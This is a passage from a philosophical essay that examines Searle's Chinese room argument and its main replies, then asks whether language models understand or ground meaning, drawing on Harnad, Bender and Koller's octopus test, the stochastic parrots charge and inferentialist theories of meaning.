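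If the man memorises the rulebook, no one can say that he is only a part of the system. However, this reply assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside that person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubted this assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parts of our brains solve the equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. Cole and Block compared the man who has memorised the rulebook to someone with multiple personalities, in whom an English speaker and a Chinese speaker share one head.

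Searle considered the possibility that part of the man understands Chinese even though the English speaker doesn't. He answered that the English part knows the stories are about restaurants, whereas the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is what the English speaker knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is over whether something else in his head knows more. Searle also complained that the systems reply begs the question, because it insists without argument that the system must understand. That complaint is fair against anyone who offers the reply as proof that the room understands. A critic who says only that the system might understand doesn't need a proof, because Searle was the one who claimed to have settled the matter.

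Searle also warned that the systems reply would put minds everywhere. We can describe a stomach as processing information, so it too must run some program, and perhaps it understands something. He later said that the molecules in a wall probably move in some pattern that matches the word processor WordStar. Block and the philosopher David Chalmers answered that going through a matching series of states isn't enough to run a program. The system must also be built so that different input would have led to different states. A wall whose molecules happened to match one Chinese conversation wouldn't have answered a different question. This seems right, and it means that the systems reply doesn't imply that walls understand.

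### The virtual mind reply

If the man with the memorised rulebook is the whole system, and this system doesn't understand Chinese, then strong AI as Searle defined it faces a problem, because it credits the computer itself with understanding. The virtual mind reply claims instead that running the right program creates a mind distinct from whatever runs it. A games console, for example, can run one clever character and one stupid one, although the console is neither. John McCarthy, quoted in Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, thought this point was enough to refute Searle in a single sentence. In his view, Searle confused his own mental qualities with those of another process that Searle might be carrying out.

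The philosopher David Cole developed the reply in 1991. He pointed out that Schank's program could only answer questions about what happened in a restaurant, but a program that passes for a Chinese speaker must also cope with "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle, and his memories and beliefs will play no part in producing them. Cole then imagined a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

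1. The Chinese answers could show one set of memories and beliefs and the Korean answers another, and each speaker could deny knowing the other's language.
2. A single mind can't both know Korean and not know it.
3. So if there is understanding behind the answers, it belongs to two different minds.
4. Two different minds can't both be identical with the one man, or with the one system.
5. So any minds that understand the questions are distinct from the man and from the system.

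Cole showed who would do the understanding if there were any, but he didn't show that there is any. A novelist can write letters from two characters who speak different languages, even though neither character exists.

Still, that seriously weakens the narrow argument. If strong AI is only the claim that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, Searle has to show that he could run it without creating such a mind. He can't find this out by examining his own thoughts, any more than the Chinese speaker could discover Searle by examining hers. Roger Penrose thought it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce a "disembodied" understanding that did not affect the person's own consciousness. He may well be right, but showing that something is implausible is much weaker than the proof Searle thought he had.

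### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means. Most people know because they have seen, cooked or eaten hamburgers. So supporters propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, and argue that this robot could understand.

Searle pointed out that the robot reply is inconsistent with strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the outside world as well as on the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and treats them like any other symbols.

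Searle was right that the robot reply concedes something to him. If a machine needs a camera and a history of dealing with hamburgers, then processing symbols by their shapes isn't enough. His second answer, that a man following instructions inside the robot still wouldn't understand the symbols, is less convincing. Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that the man might be the wrong kind of link between the robot's symbols and the world, which doesn't show that every link would fail. The systems reply also applies here, since the robot might know that it is looking at a hamburger even if the man inside it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a giant robot that rampages through Tokyo while Searle follows his instructions inside it. Nobody would hold Searle guilty, because the robot is doing the smashing.

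In 1991 Fodor made a different argument, that Searle in the room isn't running the program at all, because in a real computer one symbol must directly cause the next, without a man in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms. It does seem odd that deliberately carrying out every step of a program should disqualify someone from running it.

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols become connected to the things they represent. It is especially pressing for language models, which learn mostly from text.

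### The brain simulator reply

Schank's program worked with descriptions of restaurants, and brains may not work that way. Suppose a program instead simulates every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. According to this reply, if we deny that the computer understands the story, we must also deny that she does.

Searle found the brain simulator reply odd coming from supporters of strong AI, since he had thought the point of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined the man operating water pipes instead of handling symbols. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could even run the pipe system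 in his imagination. He argued that the program copies the pattern of neurons firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

The man's ignorance of Chinese matters very little in this version, because he only turns valves. If this version persuades us, it is because we feel that plumbing can't understand, which is the same intuition behind Leibniz's mill. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the original room was unlike a brain because one man did everything, whereas in a brain many neurons each do a little. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered by imagining a gym full of English speakers who each follow a few of the rules. He said that none of them understands Chinese and neither does the whole group, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. The Churchlands noted that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the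 whole brain does.

A thought experiment by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenges Searle further. Surgeons replace the cells of someone's brain one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the cells did, and the person goes on talking as before. If Searle is right, the words eventually stop meaning anything to the person, who never reports a change. That is hard to believe, though Searle could accept it and say that meaning fades gradually.

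Searle argued more generally that a simulation isn't the real thing. A computer simulation of a rainstorm, for example, doesn't get anyone wet. But an artificial heart really does pump blood, so some imitations are real. Chalmers suggested that a simulation of something is also an instance of it when being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Rain doesn't meet this condition because it has to be wet, and people disagree about whether understanding meets it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a defence of Searle's side, stresses that he never denied that machines could have minds. He said that our brains are machines, and that perhaps Martians have minds although their brains are made of different stuff. Some critics suggested that engineers will one day build computers with whatever causal powers thinking requires. Searle had no objection to this "many mansions"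 reply, because it drops the claim that the program is enough for thinking.

### The other minds reply

According to the other minds reply, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by their behaviour, so it seems unfair to apply a different standard to a computer that behaves just as well. Searle answered that he was asking what we think other people have when we say they understand, not how we know they have it. He said the room shows that understanding can't be just computation with the right output, because both can exist without it.

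Searle's answer assumes that nothing in the room understands, which he can't take for granted by this point in the debate. His discussion of an imaginary robot that behaves like a person and has a simulated brain is more informative. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with thoughts if we knew nothing more about it, but said we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He contrasted the robot with dogs and apes, which we know are made of much the same stuff as we are.

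Searle said that people run any number of programs, in the sense that we can correctly describe what they do as running programs. So running a program doesn't show that something doesn't think. We would also need to know whether it has the causal powers that brains have. Searle called this an empirical question, but he gave no test for those powers, and he had ruled out behaviour, the obvious test.

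Another objection comes from evolution. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and Searle's room does everything a speaker does without understanding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how understanding could have evolved if Searle is right, since it would bring no advantage. A defender of Searle could reply that understanding may be how brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if other materials could produce it differently. Similarly, natural selection can favour good flight feathers in birds even though bats fly without feathers.

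### Whether to trust the intuition

Some critics question whether the man really fails to understand Chinese. Larry Hauser argued that the man's sense that he doesn't understand it doesn't prove that he doesn't, so he may understand Chinese without being aware of it. This is possible but hard to believe, because he couldn't translate a single word or order from a menu written in Chinese. It is more reasonable to doubt our intuitions about the whole system, which is unlike anything we have met.

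The Churchlands compared the Chinese room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark, so the man decides that the theory is false. He is wrong, because he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. Similarly, the man in the Chinese room may shuffle paper too slowly for us to recognise the result as understanding.

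Dennett thought slowness mattered in itself, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, at least about thinking and consciousness. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. So the room's slowness probably affects our judgement of it more than it affects whether it understands.

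Cole tried to produce the opposite intuition. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew exactly what it was doing, mainly squirting chemicals at its neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought these neurons would find it implausible that their work added up to someone who understood English, though it does. Searle's man is in much the same position, so his view from inside the room is poor evidence about whether the whole system understands Chinese.

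### From syntax to semantics

The broad argument wouldn't need these intuitions if it were clear on other grounds that syntax isn't enough for semantics. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes on Searle's 1990 article, treats this premise as a logical truth, because one can interpret the same syntax in infinitely many ways. Searle was surely right about symbols on paper, such as Hofstadter's hyphens, where the rules favour neither of the two readings.

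A running computer is more than symbols on paper, however. Chalmers made fun of the argument by applying it to baking:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax isn't enough for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake.

A recipe can produce a crumbly cake without being crumbly itself. Likewise, a program is purely formal only as a text. When a machine runs it, physical states cause other physical states, and these might have meanings that aren't in the text.

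Searle had anticipated this. He said that the physical properties of any particular computer are irrelevant, because the same program could run on something without them. For example, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Yet every machine that runs the program must share a certain pattern of cause and effect. Searle thought that such a pattern could never produce meaning, but his critics think that the right one might. The example of the crumbly cake doesn't show that they are right, because a cake's crumbliness also depends on its flour and butter.

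One might object that the symbols in the room have meanings, since they are Chinese. Searle replied that they have meanings only because Chinese speakers use them that way, just as the road sign is about Paris only because people use it that way. He called this derived intentionality, and said that a mind must have intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. Dennett denied that anything has intrinsic intentionality, even people. Others accept that some things have it, but think that a state can get its meaning from its causal connections with other states or with things in the world. If so, a computer's states could have meanings too, but not just because its program manipulates symbols by their shapes.

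### From understanding to consciousness

In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about understanding and intentionality. In 1992, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the mind consists of conscious experiences "right down to the ground". By 2010 he described the Chinese room argument as proof that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality", and he had come to believe that intentional states must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

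The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this later conclusion. Someone who thinks that understanding can exist without consciousness may accept that no program is enough for consciousness and still hold that some program is enough for understanding. Dennett suspected that Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce awareness of meaning. The man in the room clearly isn't aware of what the Chinese symbols mean, but showing that meaning requires such awareness takes a further argument, which the story about the room doesn't supply.

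### What survives

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agreed with the critics that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that the system fails to understand it. But he thought Searle had still set the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates its symbols does not. In an earlier paper, *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, he had said that anyone who claims that a symbol-manipulating system understands must now give positive support for that claim.

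Searle's argument seems to show that running a program for Chinese doesn't prove that a thing understands Chinese, since the man who memorises the rulebook runs one too and says he understands no Chinese. But it doesn't seem to show that nothing in the room understands. Searle would also have to rule out understanding in the whole system and in any mind that the program creates, and the man's report about himself can't rule out either.

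Choi complains that the usual replies address who understands without defining understanding. The answer does depend on the definition. If understanding is a set of abilities, there is a good case that the room as a whole understands, since it can explain a story in its own words and say what would have happened if the hamburger had been good. If understanding requires an internal model, we need to look at the rulebook, and Schank's script for restaurants is a rather sparse model. If it requires the right causal history, a room that has had no contact with hamburgers may lack it. And if understanding must be conscious, the man can tell us only about his own consciousness.

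A machine with only logical competence has a weaker claim to understanding than Searle's room. Suppose the rulebook contains only the rules of first-order logic, and the man derives whatever follows from the premises people pass in to him. He still doesn't know what the symbols mean, but now the whole system can't answer a question about what a hamburger is either, unless the premises supply the answer. The systems reply is plausible for Searle's room, which can answer questions about everyday subjects, but much less plausible for this one.

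## The Chinese room applied to language models

The man in Searle's room follows instructions that programmers wrote for handling Chinese symbols. To run a language model by hand, he would instead do arithmetic with numbers that a training procedure, rather than a programmer, had adjusted to fit an enormous amount of text.

### A room full of arithmetic

Suppose the man has a numbered list of tokens and 100 billion weights printed on paper. When a question in Chinese arrives, he divides it into tokens and replaces each with its number in the list. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give an English example. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which have the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The man then does the following:

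- He looks up each token's vector, a long row of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
- He uses attention to mix the vectors, so that each one comes to reflect the tokens around it.
- He multiplies the numbers in each vector by weights and adds up the results. If two of the numbers are 0.5 and −1, and their weights are 2 and 0.3, the sum is 0.7. A fixed rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero, turns each sum into a number for the next layer.
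- After the last layer, he calculates a probability for every token in the list, writes down a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again.

Most of this is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding numbers arranged in tables. If he used each weight once per token and did one multiplication a second, each token would take him more than 3,000 years.

Unlike Schank's program, which contained a script about restaurants that anyone could read, the man's papers contain no sentence about restaurants and no rule of Chinese grammar. He can recognize the symbols he works with, as the man in the original room could not, because they are ordinary numbers, but he doesn't know that any of them have to do with hamburgers.

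### What changes in Searle's argument

Searle's narrow argument includes the premise that he could run any program without thereby understanding Chinese. A man calculating a language model's output by hand from its weights supports this premise as well as the man with the rulebook did. The premise that programs are purely formal also applies to language models, since their arithmetic does not depend on what the tokens mean. According to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), Searle had already used the example of a gym full of people following rules to answer critics who thought his argument would not apply to neural networks.

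The network does change the picture that makes it easy to believe that nothing in the room understands. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), calls the Chinese room an implementation-dependent thought experiment, meaning that its force depends on how we imagine the machine working. The trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, is just as hard if we replace the trolley with a self-driving car. The Chinese room, Kim argues, depends on two assumptions about the machine:

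- Someone wrote its rules in advance, and its symbols have no relation to one another except what the rules state.
- It has no access to what kind of processing it is doing.

These were fair descriptions of AI in 1980. But nobody wrote the rules in a trained network, and its vectors for "mountain" and "river" are related in ways that no rule states. There is also some mixed evidence that models can report on their own internal states. Kim doesn't conclude that language models understand, and grants that the formal structure of Searle's argument may still hold.

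Kim is right that a man leafing through a manual is a poor picture of a language model, but it may have been a poor picture of Searle's room too. Kim says the rulebook captures almost none of the world's structure, but even Schank's script captured something about restaurants, and a rulebook that let its user pass for a native speaker would have to capture far more. Searle allowed for any program, so the rulebook could have been a printout of a neural network from the start. Imagining the network makes it less obvious that the whole system understands nothing, though it doesn't make the man any more likely to understand Chinese.

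### Harnad's dictionary

Ten years after Searle's paper, the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that every definition leads only to more Chinese. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he argued that learning a second language this way would be very difficult. People have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world. Harnad thought it was impossible to learn a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic machine was in the same position as the first-language learner.

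Harnad called this machine's difficulty the symbol grounding problem. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A purely symbolic system connects its symbols only to other symbols, by rules that look at their shapes.
2. Nobody could learn what any symbol means from such connections alone.
3. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.
4. Our thoughts have meanings that don't depend on an outside interpreter.
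5. So thinking can't be just symbol manipulation.

Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a solution. Suppose a machine learns to recognise horses and stripes by sight. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and pick out a zebra the first time it sees one. Only some words need this direct connection with the world, and the machine can learn the rest from definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a person must already know to learn the others from a dictionary.

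Harnad wanted neural networks to connect symbols directly to the things they stand for, by learning, for example, which features of an image distinguish horses from everything else. He didn't count networks as symbol systems, because their patterns of connections don't split into parts and recombine the way sentences do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his criticism therefore applies only to symbolic AI, whereas Searle's also applies to neural networks.

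Harnad's argument applies directly to a theorem prover but only by analogy to a language model, though the analogy is fairly close. Millière and Buckner note that a network trained only on text can learn which tokens tend to follow which, but seems never to connect them with the things they stand for. It has the kind of learning that Harnad wanted but not the images. But ordinary text gives it much more to go on than a dictionary would, since it also records how people use words to tell stories, give instructions and argue. Harnad could reply that this still only connects words with other words.

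### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's idea to language models. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers use the expressions to communicate. In symbols, it is a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. The expression "Open the window!", for example, forms a pair with the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Their argument has three steps:

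1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it, so a language model can't learn meaning.

They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

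Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts and sends instructions for building it. The octopus can't build the catapult, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It sends praise instead, since B often praised A's ideas. A may accept this, but only because she assumes that whoever writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real things.

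They also cited research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers learn words best when an adult names something they are both paying attention to. This is good evidence that children need more than overheard language, but weaker evidence about a machine that reads trillions of words, because no child has ever tried to learn that way.

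### How the predictions fared

Searle assumed that the room's answers would be perfect, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried their bear problem on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its suggestions began "Take one stick and punch the bear". They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any language model trained only to predict text.

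This prediction was wrong. Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only to predict text may learn to solve mathematical problems. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, could solve school-exam problems in several steps, and that language models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Current models can also give sensible advice about bears and sticks.

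One objection to the octopus argument is that the octopus heard only two people, while language models are trained on a great deal of text about ropes, bears and weapons. Bender and Koller anticipated this and said that the amount of text was irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes a system without meaning could only memorise. A general method, such as the one in Levesque's pamphlet on addition, can cover unlimited cases without storing them.

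Defenders of the octopus argument can fairly reply that the most capable models are no longer pure language models. Developers also train them on people's rankings of answers, and often on pictures. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with something else, and gave photographs as an example. So a model that describes a photograph correctly doesn't refute their argument.

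Bender and Koller also discussed a model trained on a huge collection of Java programs without ever being shown what the programs do. They thought it absurd to expect such a model to run a program correctly. Colleagues objected that these collections include unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could learn from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and counted this as partial grounding. They may have conceded more than they intended, because unit tests are text and pretraining doesn't mark them as special, yet models have learned to write working programs. If text about what programs do can help to ground a programming language, text about what happens when people drop eggs might help to ground ordinary English.

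*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the many models that now take actions as well as write text. A model that deletes a file and then fails to open it gets some feedback from the world about the word "delete", which the octopus never got. But the feedback arrives mostly as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

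### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender and three other researchers called language models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means involving chance. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise the charge, the models glue pieces of language together according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. One can set it out as an argument:

1. A language model produces text by combining pieces of language that are likely to occur together.
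2. It can do this without any reference to what they mean.
3. So whatever meaning the text has comes from its readers, as in A's conversation with the octopus.

Some failures of earlier models fit this description. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A system that fully grasped the code should do about equally well on both, although people also misread unexpected sentences. Models that write reasoning traces do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

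Another failure looks more like parroting than it is. One model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. This failure comes from how training stores facts, rather than from an inability to infer that if she is his mother, he is her son. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models easily reverse such facts when both people are named in the prompt.

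Kim points out that the parrot charge could mean several things, and proposes describing understanding by three separate quantities:

U = (S, M, P)

S is how well a system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, M is how much access the system has to those states, and P is how much conscious experience it has. People who call a model a parrot often seem to switch between claiming that S is close to zero and claiming that P is zero. Researchers can test the first claim by looking inside models, but the same research may not bear on the second at all. The distinction is useful whether or not these three quantities are the right ones.

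### The redescription fallacy

A common argument for the parrot view is that a model trained to predict tokens can't do anything more. This is an instance of the redescription fallacy, and Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in it. The argument leaves out posttraining, which rewards models for other things, such as giving answers that people prefer. It also treats the goal of training as a full description of the resulting system. One way to predict what comes after "3 + 5 =", for instance, is to add the numbers.

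Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point about evolution, which in effect rewards animals only for surviving and reproducing. Animals nevertheless defend territories and form friendships, because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Simple goals can therefore produce complicated processes. The comparison shows that the argument from training is invalid, but not that language models understand. It also helps less with grounding, since animals evolved in contact with the things they had to deal with.

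Keller and Eisenmann think much of the scepticism rests on a second misconception, that a system either has a mental capacity at the human level or lacks it completely. On that view, one odd failure is enough to show that a model lacks the capacity. They discuss a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she will believe it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often missed the difference, and he concluded that models probably don't represent what other people believe. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that models made many fewer such errors when the story spelled out what a transparent bag implies.

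So the models may have been able to represent beliefs, and failed because they didn't work out that people can see through a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that this inference is harder for a system that has never seen a transparent bag. They use the example to defend language models, and it does count against Ullman's conclusion. But Harnad might have expected this kind of mistake from a system that had learned about bags only by reading.

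Correcting both misconceptions does not refute the main arguments. Searle's and Harnad's arguments don't depend on the goal of training, and Bender and Koller's depends mainly on what is missing from the training data.

### Whether vectors have meanings

Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, argues that language models defeat Searle's argument directly. Searle said that a computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". Wright replies that a language model's vectors are a kind of semantics, because they place words according to their meanings. He imagines a graph with animals' deadliness on one axis and their speed on the other. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, from the scorpion and √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, from the tiger, so it is more like the scorpion in these two respects.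 A real model has thousands of dimensions, and training places the words without anyone's help.

Wright expects Searle to object that this only relates words to other words. He answers that many models now also process images. If a person points a phone at an apple, such a model can identify it and suggest desserts to make with it. Wright thinks this connects the model's words to real apples. He accepts that Searle may still be right that computers don't understand, but thinks Searle would need a new argument.

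The graph is less persuasive than it looks because Wright labelled the axes. Someone who saw only the points (8, 3), (5, 2) and (10, 10) would learn that two are close together, but not that they concern deadliness, speed or animals. Searle could say that a vector is just a longer string of meaningless symbols. His answer to the robot reply also applies to the camera, since, in Müller's summary, he thought its signals would supply "just more Chinese".

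Still, Wright's argument has some force against the view that a computer's symbols have no systematic relations to what they stand for. A language model's vectors do have such relations, and the model uses them to produce its answers. The two sides disagree about whether this amounts to meaning, so neither can assume the answer.

### What model behaviour can show

Searle's argument concerns what computation is, and it already assumes that the room answers every question perfectly. His defenders therefore reply, correctly, that good answers from language models can't refute it. A model's silly mistakes don't support the argument either, because Searle never said that machines would make them.

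Searle's claim is a priori, meaning that we should be able to establish it without observing any machine. The claim that present language models don't understand is empirical. The later arguments contain claims of both kinds.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program is never enough for understanding | Searle | A priori | A good argument that the right pattern of causes is enough for meaning |
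| Symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning of their own | Harnad | A priori | A good argument that relations between symbols can be enough |
| A system trained only on text can't learn meaning | Bender and Koller | A priori, given their definition of meaning | A better definition, or an argument that text reveals enough about the world |
| Such a system can't do simple arithmetic | Bender and Koller | Empirical | Correct answers, which models now give |
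| Language models only combine likely pieces of text | Bender and three colleagues | Empirical, if it concerns how models work | Success on unfamiliar problems, or evidence from inside the models |

It isn't always clear which kind of claim someone is defending. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it every time a model succeeds is no longer predicting how models will behave.

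Müller imagines someone telling engineers who are trying to ground a machine's symbols, "Our a priori problem is unsolved, so you will not succeed," and finds this argument unsatisfactory. It also goes further than Searle, who allowed that a machine might understand because of something besides its program. Even if Searle was wrong and running the right program is enough for understanding, present models could lack understanding because they might be running the wrong programs.

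Even before chatbots became popular, researchers were divided over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language technology researchers agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense.

The a priori arguments are stronger against a machine that has only logical competence. A theorem prover is the kind of symbol system that Harnad described, and deriving more theorems would only connect its symbols with more symbols. A language model's weights are learned from text that people wrote about real things, which may give its words a connection with the world that the theorem prover's formulas lack.

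## Where a language model's words could get their meaning

Searle's argument that no program is enough for a mind depends on the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics. That premise is hard to judge without knowing something about where words get their meanings. Two theories of meaning are particularly favourable to the idea that a machine's words could have meaning. In one, a word's meaning comes from the inferences people make with it, so a machine that made the same inferences might mean the same thing by it. In the other, a word refers to something because of its history, which a machine might inherit from the people who wrote its training text.

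### The parrot that says "that's red"

The philosopher Robert Brandom's theory, inferentialism, holds that to grasp a word's meaning is to know which inferences it takes part in. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he discussed a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. He allowed that the parrot might pick out red things as reliably as a person, but denied that it understands the word "red", because it can't do anything further with what it has said. A person who says "that's red" knows it follows that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and she knows what would be a good reason for saying it.

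A language model trained only on text is almost the opposite of this parrot. It has never seen anything red, but it can say a great deal about what follows from something being red. Critics who call language models parrots usually object that the models lack contact with the world, but Brandom's parrot has that contact.

In 1986, Ned Block defended a similar theory about thoughts, conceptual role semantics, in which a concept's meaning depends on its role in a person's reasoning, perception and behaviour. The theory works best for logical words. If someone infers both A and B from "A * B", and infers "A * B" from A and B together, the star seems to need nothing more to mean "and". A theorem prover can make the same inferences, so if conceptual role semantics is right, following formal rules can be enough to give some symbols meaning.

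### Formal and material inferences

Most words aren't logical words. The inference "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, so Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" is good because of what "west" and "east" mean, and it fails if we replace "west" with "north". Philosophers call this kind of inference material. By contrast, "it is cold and wet, so it is wet" is a formal inference, which stays good whatever we substitute for "cold" and "wet".

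People make the Pittsburgh inference without having studied any logic. Brandom thought they accepted such inferences first and invented words like "if" to state them. He therefore thought it was a mistake to explain the inference as a formal one with a missing premise, that if one place is west of another, the second is east of the first. Carroll's regress gives him some support, because it shows that not every good inference can depend on a further premise, but this one still might.

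Inferentialism offers the strongest case for the sufficiency claim:

1. To understand a word is to master the inferences it takes part in.
2. A machine can master these inferences by processing symbols according to their shapes.
3. So a machine that masters enough of them understands its words.

However, this argument needs a wider sense of "logical" than the usual one. Logical competence in the usual sense doesn't depend on what the premises are about, so a theorem prover treats "west" and "north" alike until someone gives it premises about them. It might understand "and", but not "west". If we count skill at material inference as logical, the sufficiency claim becomes much more plausible, but partly because logical competence then requires knowing a lot about the world.

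### Roles learned from text

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a language model's words could get their meaning from how concepts relate to each other, which the model might have learned. Piantadosi and Hill were answering Bender and Koller, whose octopus argument assumes that words get their meaning from something outside language. They pointed out that "perpetual motion machine" means something although there couldn't be one. They also noted that a country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages. People would still recognise these as stamps, because they know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered.

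Block gives the example of the formula f = ma. Most people who use it can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how force, mass and acceleration are related, and their thoughts about the formula don't seem meaningless.

Text could teach a machine how concepts relate because people's own concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compared inferring these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. In one study they cite, the relations between colour words in a model trained on text resembled those between the colours themselves. In another, models given a few examples of real colours with their names could match up the rest. Piantadosi and Hill did not claim that language models have all of human meaning, and they treated reference as one optional part of a word's role.

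Their examples show that not every word needs a referent, but some words still may. Perpetual motion machines don't exist, but machines and motion do, and a person may need to have encountered both to understand the phrase. Harnad made the same point with his zebra example.

### Holism

If every inference contributes to a word's meaning, then any change of belief changes meanings. Suppose one person thinks whales are fish and another thinks they are mammals. They draw different conclusions from "that's a whale", so they would mean different things by "whale" and wouldn't really be disagreeing. This problem of holism would be extreme for a language model, because each round of training slightly changes many of its inferences at once.

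Defenders can say that only some inferences fix a word's meaning, but there is no agreed way to tell which. It seems better to say that people communicate when their inferences are similar enough. Piantadosi and Hill take a similar view, writing that the concept of water became richer when people discovered that water is H₂O, but had been meaningful all along. Holism therefore makes it hard to say that a model means *exactly* what we do by a word, but it is equally hard to say that two people mean exactly the same thing by it.

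### Three cities

A more serious objection is to Piantadosi and Hill's claim that having the right relations between concepts allows one to determine what the concepts refer to. The permutation argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), suggests that these relations are not enough to determine reference.

A theory might describe three cities, which from west to east are Denver, Pittsburgh and Princeton. We can reassign the names so that "Denver" names Pittsburgh, "Pittsburgh" names Princeton and "Princeton" names Denver. The table shows which pair of cities each true sentence is about.

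| Sentence | Usual reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Denver is west of Pittsburgh" | Denver, Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh, Princeton |
| "Denver is west of Princeton" | Denver, Princeton | Pittsburgh, Denver |
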